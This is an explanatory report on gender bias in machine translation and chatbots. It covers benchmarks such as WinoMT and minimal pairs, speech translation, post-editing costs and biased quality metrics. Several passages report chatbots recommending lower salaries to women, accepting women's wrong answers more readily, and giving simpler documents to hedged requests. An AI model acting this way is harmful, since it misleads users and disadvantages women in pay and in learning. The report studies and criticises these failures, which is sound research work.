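WinoMT, a test by Stanovsky and colleagues, puts the gender cue and the person it refers to in one sentence, which rules out the problem of missing context. Its 3,888 English sentences include 1,826 about a man, 1,822 about a woman and 240 with a neutral pronoun. Half of the gendered sentences fit a job's stereotype and half go against it.

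After a translation system translates the sentences, a program matches the English word for the person, such as "doctor", with a word in the translation. It identifies the gender from the form of that word or from its article. The accuracy score is the share of sentences in which this gender matches the original. When Stanovsky and colleagues had native speakers check samples, the program's results matched theirs 87% of the time on average, close to the 90% rate at which the speakers agreed with each other.

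In 2019, Google Translate scored 64% for French, 59% for German, 53% for Spanish and 40% for Italian. Microsoft's translator had the best result of any system, 74% for German.

In one error, Google Translate translated the pronoun correctly but still gave the wrong gender to the person it referred to. It translated the baker in "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen" as *el panadero*, a man, but translated "she" as *ella* later in the same Spanish sentence.

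Stanovsky and colleagues then added "pretty" before every woman's job title and "handsome" before every man's. The "pretty baker" became *la panadera bonita*, and Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53% to 64%. The pronoun already gave the baker's gender, but to use it the system had to work out who "she" was. "Pretty" helped because it stood next to the job title and is strongly associated with women.

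Translation systems can get the gender wrong even from German, where the noun itself usually shows it. In *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) adapted part of WinoMT into 288 German sentences, half about women and half about men, and translated them into seven languages with six systems. In one sentence, a female manager fires a male cleaner "because she was mad". Google Translate turned *die Managerin*, which has a feminine article and ending, into the masculine *el gerente* in Spanish.

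The table gives the share of people whose gender was translated correctly in four of the languages. It leaves out translations in which the scoring program could not detect a gender.

| Target language | Google Translate | DeepL | SYSTRAN | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 78% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| French | 73% | 93% | 87% | 95% |
| Italian | 66% | 81% | 82% | 87% |
| Russian | 60% | 61% | 53% | 67% |

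Kappl's main figures count the undetected cases as errors, which lowers some scores considerably, such as DeepL's for Italian, which drops from 81% to 62%. Neither method counts neutral words such as the Spanish *estudiante* ("student") as correct, although losing the gender this way is usually harmless. The test is small, and every system does poorly on Russian. Still, GPT-4o-mini's 99% for Spanish shows that software can preserve the gender almost every time, so Google Translate's 78% is hard to justify.

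Pivoting could explain part of the difference. In the German sentence about the manager, "she" can only be the manager, because the cleaner is grammatically masculine. In English, both nouns lose their gender and "she" could be either of them. A system that translates through English therefore has to work out from context who "she" is, which is what WinoMT was designed to test. A chatbot normally translates directly from German to Spanish, which avoids this problem. But Kappl did not test which systems used a pivot, and GPT-4o-mini differs from the others in many other ways.

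### Why the accuracy score can mislead

A model can get a respectable WinoMT score while ignoring the pronoun in most sentences. If a test had ten jobs, each appearing in one sentence with "he" and in an otherwise identical sentence with "she", a model could score 50% without using the pronouns at all. It could always use the masculine, which is right in all ten "he" sentences, or always follow the stereotype, which matches the pronoun in exactly one of each job's two sentences.

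If a model uses the pronoun for a share *m* of the jobs and gives a fixed answer for the rest, its accuracy is *m* + (1 − *m*)/2. When *m* is 20%, the model scores 60%, which is above chance even though it ignores the pronoun for four out of five jobs.

The score can also be too harsh. WinoMT counts a translation as wrong if the program finds no gender in it, which can happen when the program matches the wrong words or when an article such as the Italian *l'* is the same for both genders. Some jobs don't have a separate feminine form. Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of *sastre*, Spanish for "tailor".

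Manna and colleagues proposed a stricter measure called Minimal Pair Accuracy. It uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the pronoun, such as "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books" and the same sentence with "he". A system passes only if it translates "librarian" into Italian as *la bibliotecaria* in the first sentence and *il bibliotecario* in the second. Both models in the ten-job example would score zero.

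Three translation models that had scored between 43% and 61% on WinoMT did much worse on the pairs. OPUS-MT passed 6% of them, NLLB-200 30% and mBART 38%.

### Measuring the cue and the default separately

The team's March 2026 study, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, applied this measure to three language models translating from English into Italian. Llama2 is a general-purpose model. TowerBase is Llama2 with further training on multilingual text, including translated sentences, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase with further training on instructions to translate. All three have the same size and design, so comparing them shows what each stage of training added.

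A failed pair doesn't show which gender the model favours, so the researchers also measured its default, which they call Prior Bias. They replaced "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair", so that no gender is correct. They then calculated the shares of masculine and feminine forms among the translations in which the program detected a gender.

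| Model | WinoMT accuracy | Pairs right on both sides | Masculine share with "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 48.9% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 36.7% | 75.2% |

TowerBase was no better than Llama2 on any of these measures, although earlier work had found that its extra training improved its translations in general. The instruction training nearly tripled the share of pairs the model got right and weakened its masculine default. Even so, TowerInstruct got almost two in three pairs wrong and did slightly worse than the older mBART.

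TowerInstruct's accuracy for women was 52%, up from TowerBase's 23%, but its accuracy for men was 73%, down from 78%. These scores alone don't show why it improved, because a model that had only become more likely to use feminine forms would show the same pattern. The pairs rule out that shift as the whole explanation, because a model passes only if it changes its answer when the pronoun changes.

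The models also did much better on some jobs than others. Of the pairs that Llama2 got right, 73% were about jobs that people associate with women, and for TowerBase the share was 77%. To get the librarian right, a model has to switch to the masculine when the source uses "he", and the masculine is already its general default. The mechanic is harder because "she" has to override both that default and the stereotype, and neither Llama2 nor TowerBase ever produced *la meccanica*. TowerInstruct's successes were split almost evenly between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men.

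A model could pass a pair by making everyone in the sentence feminine, so a pass doesn't prove that it linked the pronoun to the right person. The researchers therefore measured attention, the weight that parts of a model give to each earlier word as it writes the next one. In one of the most responsive parts, the weight on "she" was between 0.11 and 0.19 when the models wrote the word for the right person, and no more than 0.04 when they wrote the word for the other person. This suggests that the models did link the pronoun to the right person in the pairs they passed.

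Attention to "she" was also higher in TowerBase than in Llama2, although TowerBase passed no more pairs. The study suggests that TowerBase had learned to attend more to the pronoun but didn't yet use it when translating. That is plausible, but the researchers measured attention only in pairs that the models got right, so the figures don't cover the failures. Attention weights are also correlational, so they don't establish what caused a translation.

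The percentages apply only to small, fairly old models and one language pair, but larger systems can make the same mistake. In September 2025, ChatGPT translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" with the feminine *la governante*, and a farmer referred to as "she" with the masculine *il contadino*. The researchers chose these sentences as illustrations, so they don't show how often the mistake happens.

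### How often it happens in ordinary text

WinoMT sentences are designed to make the gender cue hard to use, and ordinary sentences are often easier. Rescigno and colleagues annotated English sentences from TED talks. When the English made it clear that someone was a woman and the Italian translation marked a gender, TowerInstruct used the masculine in 8 of 112 cases (7%) and mBART in 25 of 113 (22%). TowerInstruct never used the feminine for a man, and mBART did so in 2 of 167 cases.

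TowerInstruct kept the feminine gender for 93% of the women in the talks, compared with 52% in WinoMT. Part of this difference arises because WinoMT counts undetected genders as errors, while Rescigno and colleagues exclude them. But even if all of TowerInstruct's undetected cases in WinoMT were correct, its overall accuracy there would rise only from 59% to 71%. The talks also contain phrases such as "my mother" or "these women", which are much clearer cues to gender than a pronoun that could refer to either of two people.

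Even when the source makes a person's gender clear, a system can translate it correctly and then get it wrong later in the same sentence. One speaker recalled that many of the women she worked with "had to leave once they got married, because the husbands wouldn't let them work". Both systems used the feminine *sposate* for "married" but, a few words later, translated "them" as the masculine pronoun *li*.

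## How apps guess the gender of the person using them

People seldom mention their own gender when they speak, because listeners can usually see or hear them. If a woman says "I got tired" in English, her words don't reveal her gender, but in Hindi a man says *main thak gaya* and a woman says *main thak gayi*. Unlike the doctor or nurse in a test sentence, she is using the app and could quickly tell it her gender. An app that doesn't ask has to rely on her other words, her voice or something she told it earlier. If it uses none of these, it will probably choose the masculine form.

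### "I" and "you" in Hindi, Arabic and Hebrew

Some languages mark the gender of the speaker, some also mark the gender of the person addressed, and they do it on different words.

| English | Language | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| I got tired | Hindi | *main thak gaya* | *main thak gayi* |
| I am happy | Arabic | *ana sa'id* | *ana sa'ida* |
| I am tired | Hebrew | *ani ayef* | *ani ayefa* |
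| You got tired | Hindi | *aap thak gaye* | *aap thak gayi* |
| You write | Arabic | *anta taktub* | *anti taktubin* |
| You write | Hebrew | *ata kotev* | *at kotevet* |

Some sentences can be translated without guessing the speaker's gender. The Arabic verb form for "I write" is the same for men and women, and so is the Hindi for "I ate", *maine khana khaya*.

Some masculine and feminine forms also sound different but are spelled the same. In Hebrew, "I want" is *ani rotze* from a man and *ani rotza* from a woman, but both are written the same way because everyday Hebrew leaves out most vowels. The same goes for the Arabic "for you", which is *laka* to a man and *laki* to a woman. A written translation of these words can't get the gender wrong, but an app that reads it aloud has to choose one form.

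The wording of some sentences depends on the gender of both the speaker and the listener. "I want you to come" has four spoken versions in Hebrew. A man says *ani rotze she-tavo* to a man and *ani rotze she-tavo'i* to a woman, while a woman says *ani rotza she-tavo* to a man and *ani rotza she-tavo'i* to a woman.

Nizar Habash, Houda Bouamor and their colleagues built the Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus, which pairs Arabic subtitle sentences with versions for a speaker of the other gender. Its second edition does the same for the person addressed. A program trained on these pairs can take a finished Arabic translation and change only the words that have to agree with the two people's genders, but someone still has to supply those genders.

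In live translation, an app can use a speaker's voice to guess their gender, but not the gender of the person they're addressing. If a woman asks her husband "Are you tired?", a Hebrew translation needs the masculine *ata ayef*, and an app that matched the form to her voice would get it wrong. The app could use the husband's voice instead, but only if he has already spoken.

### How a chatbot addresses its user

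A chatbot writing in English can address the user as "you" without choosing a gender. In Hebrew, even a singular instruction in a recipe is gendered. "Add the flour" begins with *hosef* to a man and *hosifi* to a woman, so a chatbot that guesses wrong could repeat the mistake in every step. Hebrew recipes often use the plural, which avoids this problem.

In Hindi, a chatbot's sentences about itself can also require a masculine or feminine verb. "I can help" is *main madad kar sakta hoon* in the masculine and *main madad kar sakti hoon* in the feminine. Neither form misgenders anyone, but either one gives a text-only assistant a gender that it doesn't have in English.

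A chatbot often has better clues than a translation app. If a user writes *main thak gayi* in Hindi, the ending shows that she is a woman, which the model can use when it replies. That clue is missing if she writes in English and asks for an answer in Hindi. She can then state a preference in the conversation or in the custom instructions that ChatGPT applies to new chats. ChatGPT's memory feature can also make a new request unnecessary. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) notes that this feature lets the chatbot draw on what a user has said before, which may include the user's gender.

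A user's writing style is a much less reliable clue. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) cites studies in which software predicted writers' gender from their vocabulary and style, and others finding that women on average use more hedges and polite phrases than men. It describes these differences as dependent on context. They are also only averages, so a chatbot that picked the feminine *hosifi* because a user wrote "maybe" and "please" would often be wrong.

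### Translating the text or translating the speech

Speech translation traditionally has two stages. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text, then a translation model translates the text. The translation model receives only the words, not the sound of the voice, so a man and a woman who both say "I got tired" get the same Hindi sentence.

A direct system translates the recording without first transcribing it. Its input still contains the speaker's voice, including the pitch, so in principle it can choose *gaya* for some speakers and *gayi* for others.

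Researchers at Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute, created an early benchmark called MuST-SHE to test whether systems guess the speaker's gender. According to VentureBeat's *new benchmark measures gender bias in speech translation systems*, they argued that speech translation systems can show gender bias and that audio could provide clues to gender that the text lacks. For example, "I was born in Mumbai" is the same in English for any speaker, but in Italian a man would say *sono nato a Mumbai* and a woman *sono nata a Mumbai*.

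*Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* (2020) noted that access to the speaker's voice had helped direct systems translate gender, but that they were still biased. It therefore compared ways of supplying these systems with the speaker's gender, so that they would not depend on sound alone.

A model with access to the voice can still use *nato* for a woman, largely because of its training data. Recordings paired with human translations are scarce, so developers often transcribe a recording and run the transcript through a text translation system. That system has no access to the voice and usually produces the masculine. The direct model is then trained on thousands of recordings of women whose "correct" translation is masculine, so it learns to ignore the voice. Human-made data can have a similar slant. Aggarwal (2024), in *Mitigating gender bias in speech-to-speech translation*,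 observes that standard collections of paired sentences often default to masculine forms in Hindi.

*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025), a Microsoft study, addresses this problem in the training data. The researchers used a language model to correct the training translations so that they matched each speaker's gender, then trained the speech model further on the corrected pairs. They report a 70% improvement for female speakers. Their model doesn't need to be told the speaker's gender, though it can also accept a stated gender or ignore the voice when choosing which gender to use.

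Newer designs are not necessarily better at using the speaker's voice. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues tested several models translating from English into French, Italian and Spanish. They trained a small separate program to predict the speaker's gender from the numbers inside each model, which works only if the model has kept that information. It worked for traditional direct models, but not for newer ones that connect a speech component to an existing text translation model. The newer models also had a stronger masculine default. Their design lets developers reuse a good text translator, but information about the speaker's gender apparently gets lost where the two parts connect, much as it does in the two-stage design.

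In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues studied how models that keep the speaker's voice use it. They found that the part of the model that predicts the next word leaned strongly towards the masculine, but the sound of the voice could override this. The model with the better gender accuracy used words such as "I" to connect a gendered word to the speaker. It also drew on information spread across many sound frequencies rather than mainly on pitch. The link to "I" matters because a system that matched every gendered ending to the voice would use feminine endings for a female speaker's brother.

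Consumer products have moved towards direct translation. In November 2025, Google described a direct system that translates speech in the original speaker's voice with a delay of about two seconds. A month later, it began testing live translation through headphones in Google Translate, intended to keep each speaker's tone, emphasis and cadence. But reproducing a voice and choosing the right grammar are separate tasks, so a system could copy a woman's voice perfectly and still use the masculine *thak gaya* for her.

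### Correcting the endings afterwards

The Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Indore announced a different approach in September 2026. Its tool, HGAST (short for Hierarchical Gender Arbitration for Speech Translation), corrects translations from English into Hindi, Marathi and Gujarati after another system has produced them. Free Press Journal's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool HGAST To Fix Gender Bias* (2026) describes four steps:

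1. The tool analyses the recording to detect the speaker's gender.
2. It examines the structure of the translated sentence to work out which verb form is correct.
3. A language model, restricted to verified substitutions, replaces the wrong words.
4. A final check makes sure that the meaning, grammar and sentence structure have not otherwise changed.

Suppose a woman says "I got tired and my brother went home", and the translation app returns *main thak gaya aur mera bhai ghar chala gaya*. Both verbs end in the masculine *gaya*. The first should be *gayi* because it refers to her, but the second is correct because it refers to her brother. A simple search-and-replace would get one of them wrong, so the tool needs the second step.

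HGAST effectively restores the information that a two-stage system loses when it transcribes speech. The translation model doesn't need retraining, so a developer could in principle add the tool to an existing product. Rediff's *IIT Indore Develops AI Tool To Correct Gender Bias* (2026) reports that the tool's accuracy for female speakers is up to 98.88% in Hindi and 100% in Marathi.

Accuracy for women can't show on its own how well the method works, even when the figures are this high. A tool that made every first-person verb feminine would also score 100% for women, and it would misgender every man. It matters just as much how often the method changes a man's correct *gaya* to *gayi*. The result also depends on the first step. If the tool mistakes a man's voice for a woman's, the later steps will put his verbs in the wrong gender, and a check on meaning and grammar won't catch the mistake,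 because *main thak gayi* is a correct Hindi sentence.

### Pitch is not gender

Men's voices are lower than women's on average, but the ranges overlap, and a voice doesn't determine which grammatical form a person uses. A trans woman may use feminine forms but have a voice that software classifies as male. For a non-binary person, both available forms may be wrong. *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems* warned in 2020 that relying only on the voice could be unsuitable or even problematic for certain users, and Conti and colleagues say that both voice-based assumptions and masculine defaults can misgender speakers. They found that a model uses more than pitch, but the objection still applies because the other frequencies are also part of the voice.

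Testing methods can hide these errors. In one experiment, *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) uses a language model to grade translations. The model's instructions are to determine the speaker's gender from the voice and to give a low score if the translation's gender is wrong or ambiguous. If the model followed these instructions, it would mark down a correct translation for a woman whose voice it classified as male. It would also penalise a translation that avoided gender, even though some speakers would prefer one.

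The best reply to the objection is that the usual alternative is worse. Imagine 500 men and 500 women who each say one sentence that needs a gendered form. An app that always uses the masculine misgenders all 500 women. An app that classifies the voice correctly 95% of the time, and then always picks the matching form, misgenders 25 women and 25 men. (The 95% is an invented figure, but voice classification would have to be extremely poor to do worse than the masculine default.)

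The fifty errors fall on the same few people, though, who get the wrong form in nearly every conversation because the software keeps misclassifying their voices. Some of them will be trans, and an error based on how they sound may hurt them more than a default that everyone gets. An app that always says *gaya* applies a crude default to all its users, but one that switches to *gaya* after listening to a particular woman has misgendered her because of her voice.

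Human interpreters also go by voice and appearance, but a client can correct an interpreter once and expect the correction to last for the rest of the meeting. An app should offer at least that much. The Microsoft model shows that this is technically feasible, because it has separate modes for following the gender a user states, using the voice, and ignoring the voice.

Using a person's voice to guess their gender therefore seems reasonable when they have expressed no preference, but hard to defend when it overrides one. For "I", the app can at least ask the user, though asking has its own difficulties, including legal limits on collecting information about gender.

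### Does a chatbot answer women and men differently?

A chatbot needs a user's gender to write correct Hebrew, but not to draft an English email or recommend a salary. Two studies tested whether gender, or wording associated with it, affects a chatbot's answers even when gender isn't needed.

Van Koevering and Field (2026), both at Johns Hopkins University, tested the effect of wording in *It's How You Ask*. They took 427 real requests from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Of these, 200 asked for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. The first version used features that earlier research had found to be more common in women's language: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The second was direct and plain. For example,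 a request for a visa cover letter became "Could you possibly help us out" in the first version and a simple instruction to write the letter in the second.

GPT-4 and three open models (Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model) then answered both versions. The hedged requests generally got simpler and less formal documents. The table shows GPT-4's average results. The grade level estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs. The formality score rises as a text uses more nouns and similar words relative to verbs and similar words.

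| GPT-4's answers | Hedged request | Direct request |
|---|---|---|
| Emails, grade level | 9.6 | 9.9 |
| Job applications, grade level | 13.3 | 13.7 |
| Emails, formality | 60.2 | 63.1 |
| Job applications, formality | 66.0 | 67.7 |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. The grade-level formula adds 0.39 for each extra word in the average sentence, so one more word per sentence would produce about the same gap as the one in job applications. A higher grade level is also not clearly better, since many guides to business writing recommend shorter words and sentences. The paper also describes the answers to hedged requests as shorter, but the evidence is weak. Word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, and that difference was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the test with names added.

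The effect seems to be only partly due to models simply copying the style of the request. Van Koevering and Field checked whether each property of a request, such as its readability, predicted the same property of the answer. It explained at most 34% of the variation, and no more than about 7% for grade level. Models also didn't become significantly more polite when requests were much more polite.

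A bigger problem is that the artificial hedged requests seemed less realistic. Raters gave them an average of 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the direct versions and 4.37 for real requests. The hedged email requests contained an average of nine hedges each. In ordinary WildChat text, only about 5% of full sentences had a hedge, and fewer than 1% had a tag question. The experiment's requests therefore used this style much more heavily than most women would, so the effect in everyday use is probably smaller.

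It is also doubtful that the models were reacting to gender. When the researchers repeated the experiment with an instruction to sign the document with a common man's or woman's name, the name did not significantly affect the complexity of the answers. They suggest that the models may use style as a stand-in for gender, because information about style and about the name's gender was easiest to detect at the same layer of the Llama model. But they also found that the two were largely independent within that layer, which fits the simpler explanation that the models respond to hedging itself. If so, women would be affected to the extent that they hedge more, and men who hedge would be affected too. Field made a similar point in Dunham (2026), *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, saying that the result applies to anyone who uses this kind of language.

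The only evidence on whether colleagues would notice the difference comes from GPT-4, which compared 105 pairs of its own answers without being told which was which. On competence, it rated 67 pairs as ties, the author of the answer to the direct request as more competent in 25, and the other author as more competent in 11. Van Koevering told Dunham that the AI chose the answers to the direct requests "most of the time", which is true only if the ties are left out. The paper describes this comparison as preliminary, and it involved no human readers.

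In the salary study by Sorokovikova and colleagues, the user stated their gender outright (for example, "I am a female"), gave a job and asked what salary to request in an interview in Denver in 2024. The researchers varied the field (law, medicine, engineering, business administration or social sciences) and the level (junior or senior). Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B each answered every version 30 times to even out randomness.

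The study reports cases in which the models recommended substantially lower salaries to women than to men. Its main figure is that 111 of 400 comparisons (27.8%) showed a significant difference, far more than the 20 or so expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. But only 40 of the 400 comparisons were between a man and a woman, because for each job and model the study compared one pair of sexes, six pairs of ethnic groups and three pairs of migrant types. The total doesn't show how many of those 40 were significant.

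The researchers also combined the characteristics with the highest and lowest average recommendations. A "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases. The two differ in gender, ethnicity and migrant status, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of being a woman either.

Even so, advising women to ask for lower salaries is worrying. A woman who asks for less may be paid less, which matters more than getting a slightly simpler email, and she can't see what the chatbot would have told a man. An applicant's sex also gives no information about the job. If the model suggests lower salaries to women because women earn less on average, its advice helps to preserve the gap.

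The direction of the bias varied by task. Sorokovikova and colleagues also had users state their sex, answer a multiple-choice question and ask whether they were right. Wherever the difference was significant, the models accepted women's answers more often than men's, including when the answers were wrong. A student who is told that a wrong answer is right has received worse help, even though this may look like favouritism. When the researchers instead told the model to be a man or a woman and gave it a knowledge test, its scores hardly changed.

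Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their numbers aren't reliable estimates for current chatbots. The salary prompts stated the user's sex right before the question, but a chatbot with memory might have stored it months earlier. Neither study tested whether a detail from that long ago has the same effect.

If it does, the detail that lets a chatbot address a woman correctly in languages such as Hindi and Hebrew could also lower the salary it recommends to her. Developers could avoid this by separating the two tasks, as HGAST does for translation. One model would write the answer without access to the user's gender, and a second step would adjust only the gendered word endings.

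## What a wrong gender costs the user

Suppose a woman needs a short biography for an Italian website. She writes in English: "I was born in Leeds and moved to Turin in 2015. I am a researcher, and last year I was appointed director of the laboratory. I am very proud of my students." The text has no gender cue, so an app with a masculine default would return:

*Sono nato a Leeds e mi sono trasferito a Torino nel 2015. Sono un ricercatore e l'anno scorso sono stato nominato direttore del laboratorio. Sono molto orgoglioso dei miei studenti.*

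An Italian reader will assume that a man wrote this. The woman has to change eight words to put it right.

| English | Masculine translation | Corrected version | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| I was born | *sono nato* | *sono nata* | 1 |
| (I) moved | *mi sono trasferito* | *mi sono trasferita* | 1 |
| I am a researcher | *sono un ricercatore* | *sono una ricercatrice* | 2 |
| I was appointed director | *sono stato nominato direttore* | *sono stata nominata direttrice* | 3 |
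| I am very proud | *sono molto orgoglioso* | *sono molto orgogliosa* | 1 |

That is 8 of the 30 words, or about 27 per 100, compared with none for a man. She also has to know which words to leave alone, since *laboratorio* and *studenti* are already correct. If she overlooks *stato*, her biography will contain *sono stato nominata*, which is ungrammatical for anyone.

Researchers can measure this unfairness through post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation by hand. They can have people correct the same translation once for a woman and once for a man, then compare the minutes spent and the words changed.

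### What the extra work amounts to

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, ran this experiment with 74 professional translators and 14 Italian high-school students, who all corrected Google Translate output. The professionals worked from English into Italian, Spanish or German, and the students into Italian. Each person corrected about 30 sentences, making roughly half feminine and the rest masculine, and nobody corrected the same translation for both genders. They could also fix other essential errors.

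The sentences were of three kinds, with 250 for each gender in every condition. Some came from Wikipedia biographies and had no gender cue, such as one saying that Hatoyama "worked as assistant professor". Others, also from Wikipedia, stated the gender and came in matching versions with "she" and "he". The rest were first-person sentences from TED talks, such as "I immediately began to doubt myself".

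In the table, each cell gives the feminine figure, then the masculine one. Times are in hours and minutes for the whole set.

| Sentences, language and editors | Editing time | Edits per 100 words | Sentences changed, out of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, gender stated, Italian, professionals | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| TED talks, Italian, professionals | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
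| Wikipedia, no cue, Italian, professionals | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
| Wikipedia, no cue, Spanish, professionals | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
| Wikipedia, no cue, German, professionals | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |
| Wikipedia, no cue, Italian, students | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |

(The paper prints 5.47 as the masculine edit rate for German, but its own averages work only with 2.54.)

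On average, the feminine versions took 2 hours 27 minutes and the masculine ones 1 hour 8 minutes, a difference of about 19 seconds per sentence. The feminine versions also needed 3.2 times as many edits. The figure of four times in the paper's introduction is true of some conditions but not of the average.

The gap was smallest when the English stated the gender, but the feminine versions still took 47 minutes longer. This part of the gap is the hardest to excuse, because the English included "she" or another cue to the correct form.

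Savoldi and colleagues report that making the no-cue Italian sentences feminine took professionals 11.0 more edits per 100 words than making them masculine, and took students 11.4 more. Both groups spent about 100 extra minutes. In percentage terms, the gap was much larger for the students (636% more edits, against 202% for the professionals) because they mostly ignored other flaws in the translations, so the masculine versions took them almost no work.

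The times probably exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the researchers counted any sentence an editor left unchanged as taking zero seconds, though the editor still had to read it. In the no-cue Italian set, professionals changed 173 more sentences for the feminine version. If it takes eight seconds to read a sentence and its translation, reading accounts for about 23 of the 101 extra minutes, which still leaves more than an hour of additional work.

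Every sentence in the experiment also needed a gendered form, as sentences in biographies and CVs often do. The gap would be much smaller in a recipe or a news report about inflation. The study covers only masculine and feminine forms, so it doesn't measure the work for a non-binary user, who may have no standard form to switch to. Google has changed its translation system since 2024, although it still favoured the masculine in the Portuguese test from early 2026.

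### Who pays for it

A woman who doesn't correct the text herself may hire a translator. Savoldi and colleagues estimated the price for an average Italian set of 5,629 English words, starting from a full translation rate of €0.09 per word. Post-editing costs less than translating from scratch, and some agencies base the discount on how much the translator has to change. In the price list the researchers used, the client pays 35% of the full rate for up to 10 edits per 100 words and 40% for 10 to 20.

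The professionals averaged 10.9 edits per 100 words for the feminine versions and 4.6 for the masculine ones. The woman would therefore pay about €203 (5,629 × €0.036) for the feminine text, 14% more than the roughly €177 (5,629 × €0.0315) for the masculine text of the same biography.

The 14% surcharge depends heavily on where the price bands begin. If the feminine version had needed 9.9 edits per 100 words instead of 10.9, it would have cost the same as the masculine one. If an agency priced each of the three Italian sets separately, only the Wikipedia sentences without a gender cue would cost more in the feminine. The same bands would also add 14% for the Spanish and German sets. A 14% surcharge is therefore plausible for some texts but isn't a general estimate of what women pay.

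Other agencies charge a fixed price per word, so the client pays about €177 for either gender and the translator does the extra work on the feminine version unpaid. In the three Italian sets, professionals took about 1.8 times as long to correct the feminine versions. Savoldi and colleagues point out that a fixed price could tempt translators to make fewer corrections than a feminine text needs.

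### Bias scores are a poor guide to effort

Most research on gender bias in translation relies on automatic scores, which are cheap and easy to repeat but don't measure how much work a wrong gender makes for people. One common score, BLEU, measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human reference translation. The collections used in the experiment have two references for each sentence, one feminine and one masculine. A program scores the app's output against both, and the difference indicates how far the output leans towards one gender.

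That difference only weakly reflects the burden on users. Savoldi and colleagues compared it with the work needed to make each sentence feminine and found a correlation of −0.19 for edits and −0.18 for time. The correlations are negative because a higher BLEU score is better, while more effort is worse. They account for less than 4% of the variation in effort between sentences. COMET, a newer score that uses a neural network, did slightly worse.

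The scores also make the problem look smaller. For the no-cue Italian sentences, BLEU was 23% lower against the feminine references and COMET was only 4% lower, but the feminine versions took 178% longer to edit. These percentages measure different things, so they needn't match, but a developer who saw only the 4% could easily conclude that women get nearly the same service as men.

A developer could still use BLEU to find out which kind of text causes the most trouble, but not to estimate how much time a particular user will lose. Across the three Italian sets, the BLEU gap was 2.0 points for sentences that stated the gender, 6.4 for the TED talks and 9.2 for the biographies with no gender cues. The extra editing time rose in the same order, from 47 to 66 to 101 minutes. The study didn't compare editing effort with accuracy scores such as WinoMT's.

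Later work has found that some automatic scores are themselves biased. Quality-estimation programs score a translation without a human translation to compare it with, so companies can use them on new text. Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues tested several in *Watching the Watchers* (2024). When the English had no gender cue, most of the programs scored the masculine translation significantly higher than the feminine one. Most also scored a gendered translation higher than a gender-neutral one. In two families of programs, the larger models had a stronger masculine bias.

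A company that used such a program to choose between candidate translations could therefore strengthen the masculine default while believing it was improving quality. *FairQE* (2026) proposes a system of several AI agents to reduce this bias.

### When the user cannot see the error

The woman with the biography can correct it only if she reads Italian. If she doesn't, she publishes it uncorrected, and an experiment that measures editing time would record no harm to her. Savoldi and colleagues expect the harm to be greater for people with weaker language skills, since they may miss errors or need a dictionary to fix them, but the study didn't test this.

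The closest evidence comes from an experiment on translation errors other than wrong gender. For *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 452 visitors at a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker look for a lost item. They read her messages in Spanish with an English translation, judged the translation and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. Two of the four translations contained errors.

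People who spoke Spanish well noticed the errors. Those with some Spanish noticed awkward English but not changes in meaning. Those with none didn't reliably notice either problem, even though phrases like "bristle instrument" for a string instrument were visibly awkward in English. When an error pointed to the wrong picture, people with little or no Spanish chose the right one less often. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these users relied on the translations more because they had no way to check them than because they trusted them.

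Those visitors could at least read the translation. The woman with the biography understands the original but not the Italian, so she would probably notice even less. A wrong ending such as *nato* leaves the sentence fluent, so it doesn't look like a mistake to an untrained reader. Participants in the museum experiment also learned after each choice whether they had picked the right picture, but Italian readers who don't know the woman can't tell her that her biography is wrong.

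The obvious ways to check a translation don't work well for gender. She could translate the Italian back into English, but *sono nato* and *sono nata* both become "I was born", so the error wouldn't show. (This works better for text about someone else, where the English may contain "he".) A quality-estimation score probably won't reveal the error either, since most of these programs score masculine forms higher. She could tell a chatbot that the writer is a woman and ask it to check every ending, but because she doesn't know Italian, she may not know that it marks gender here.

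### What equal-treatment law covers

EU law bans sex discrimination in services as well as at work. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2004/113/EC* (2004) applies to companies and public bodies that offer goods or services to the public. It prohibits direct discrimination, which is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of sex. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage. A company can defend such a practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means.

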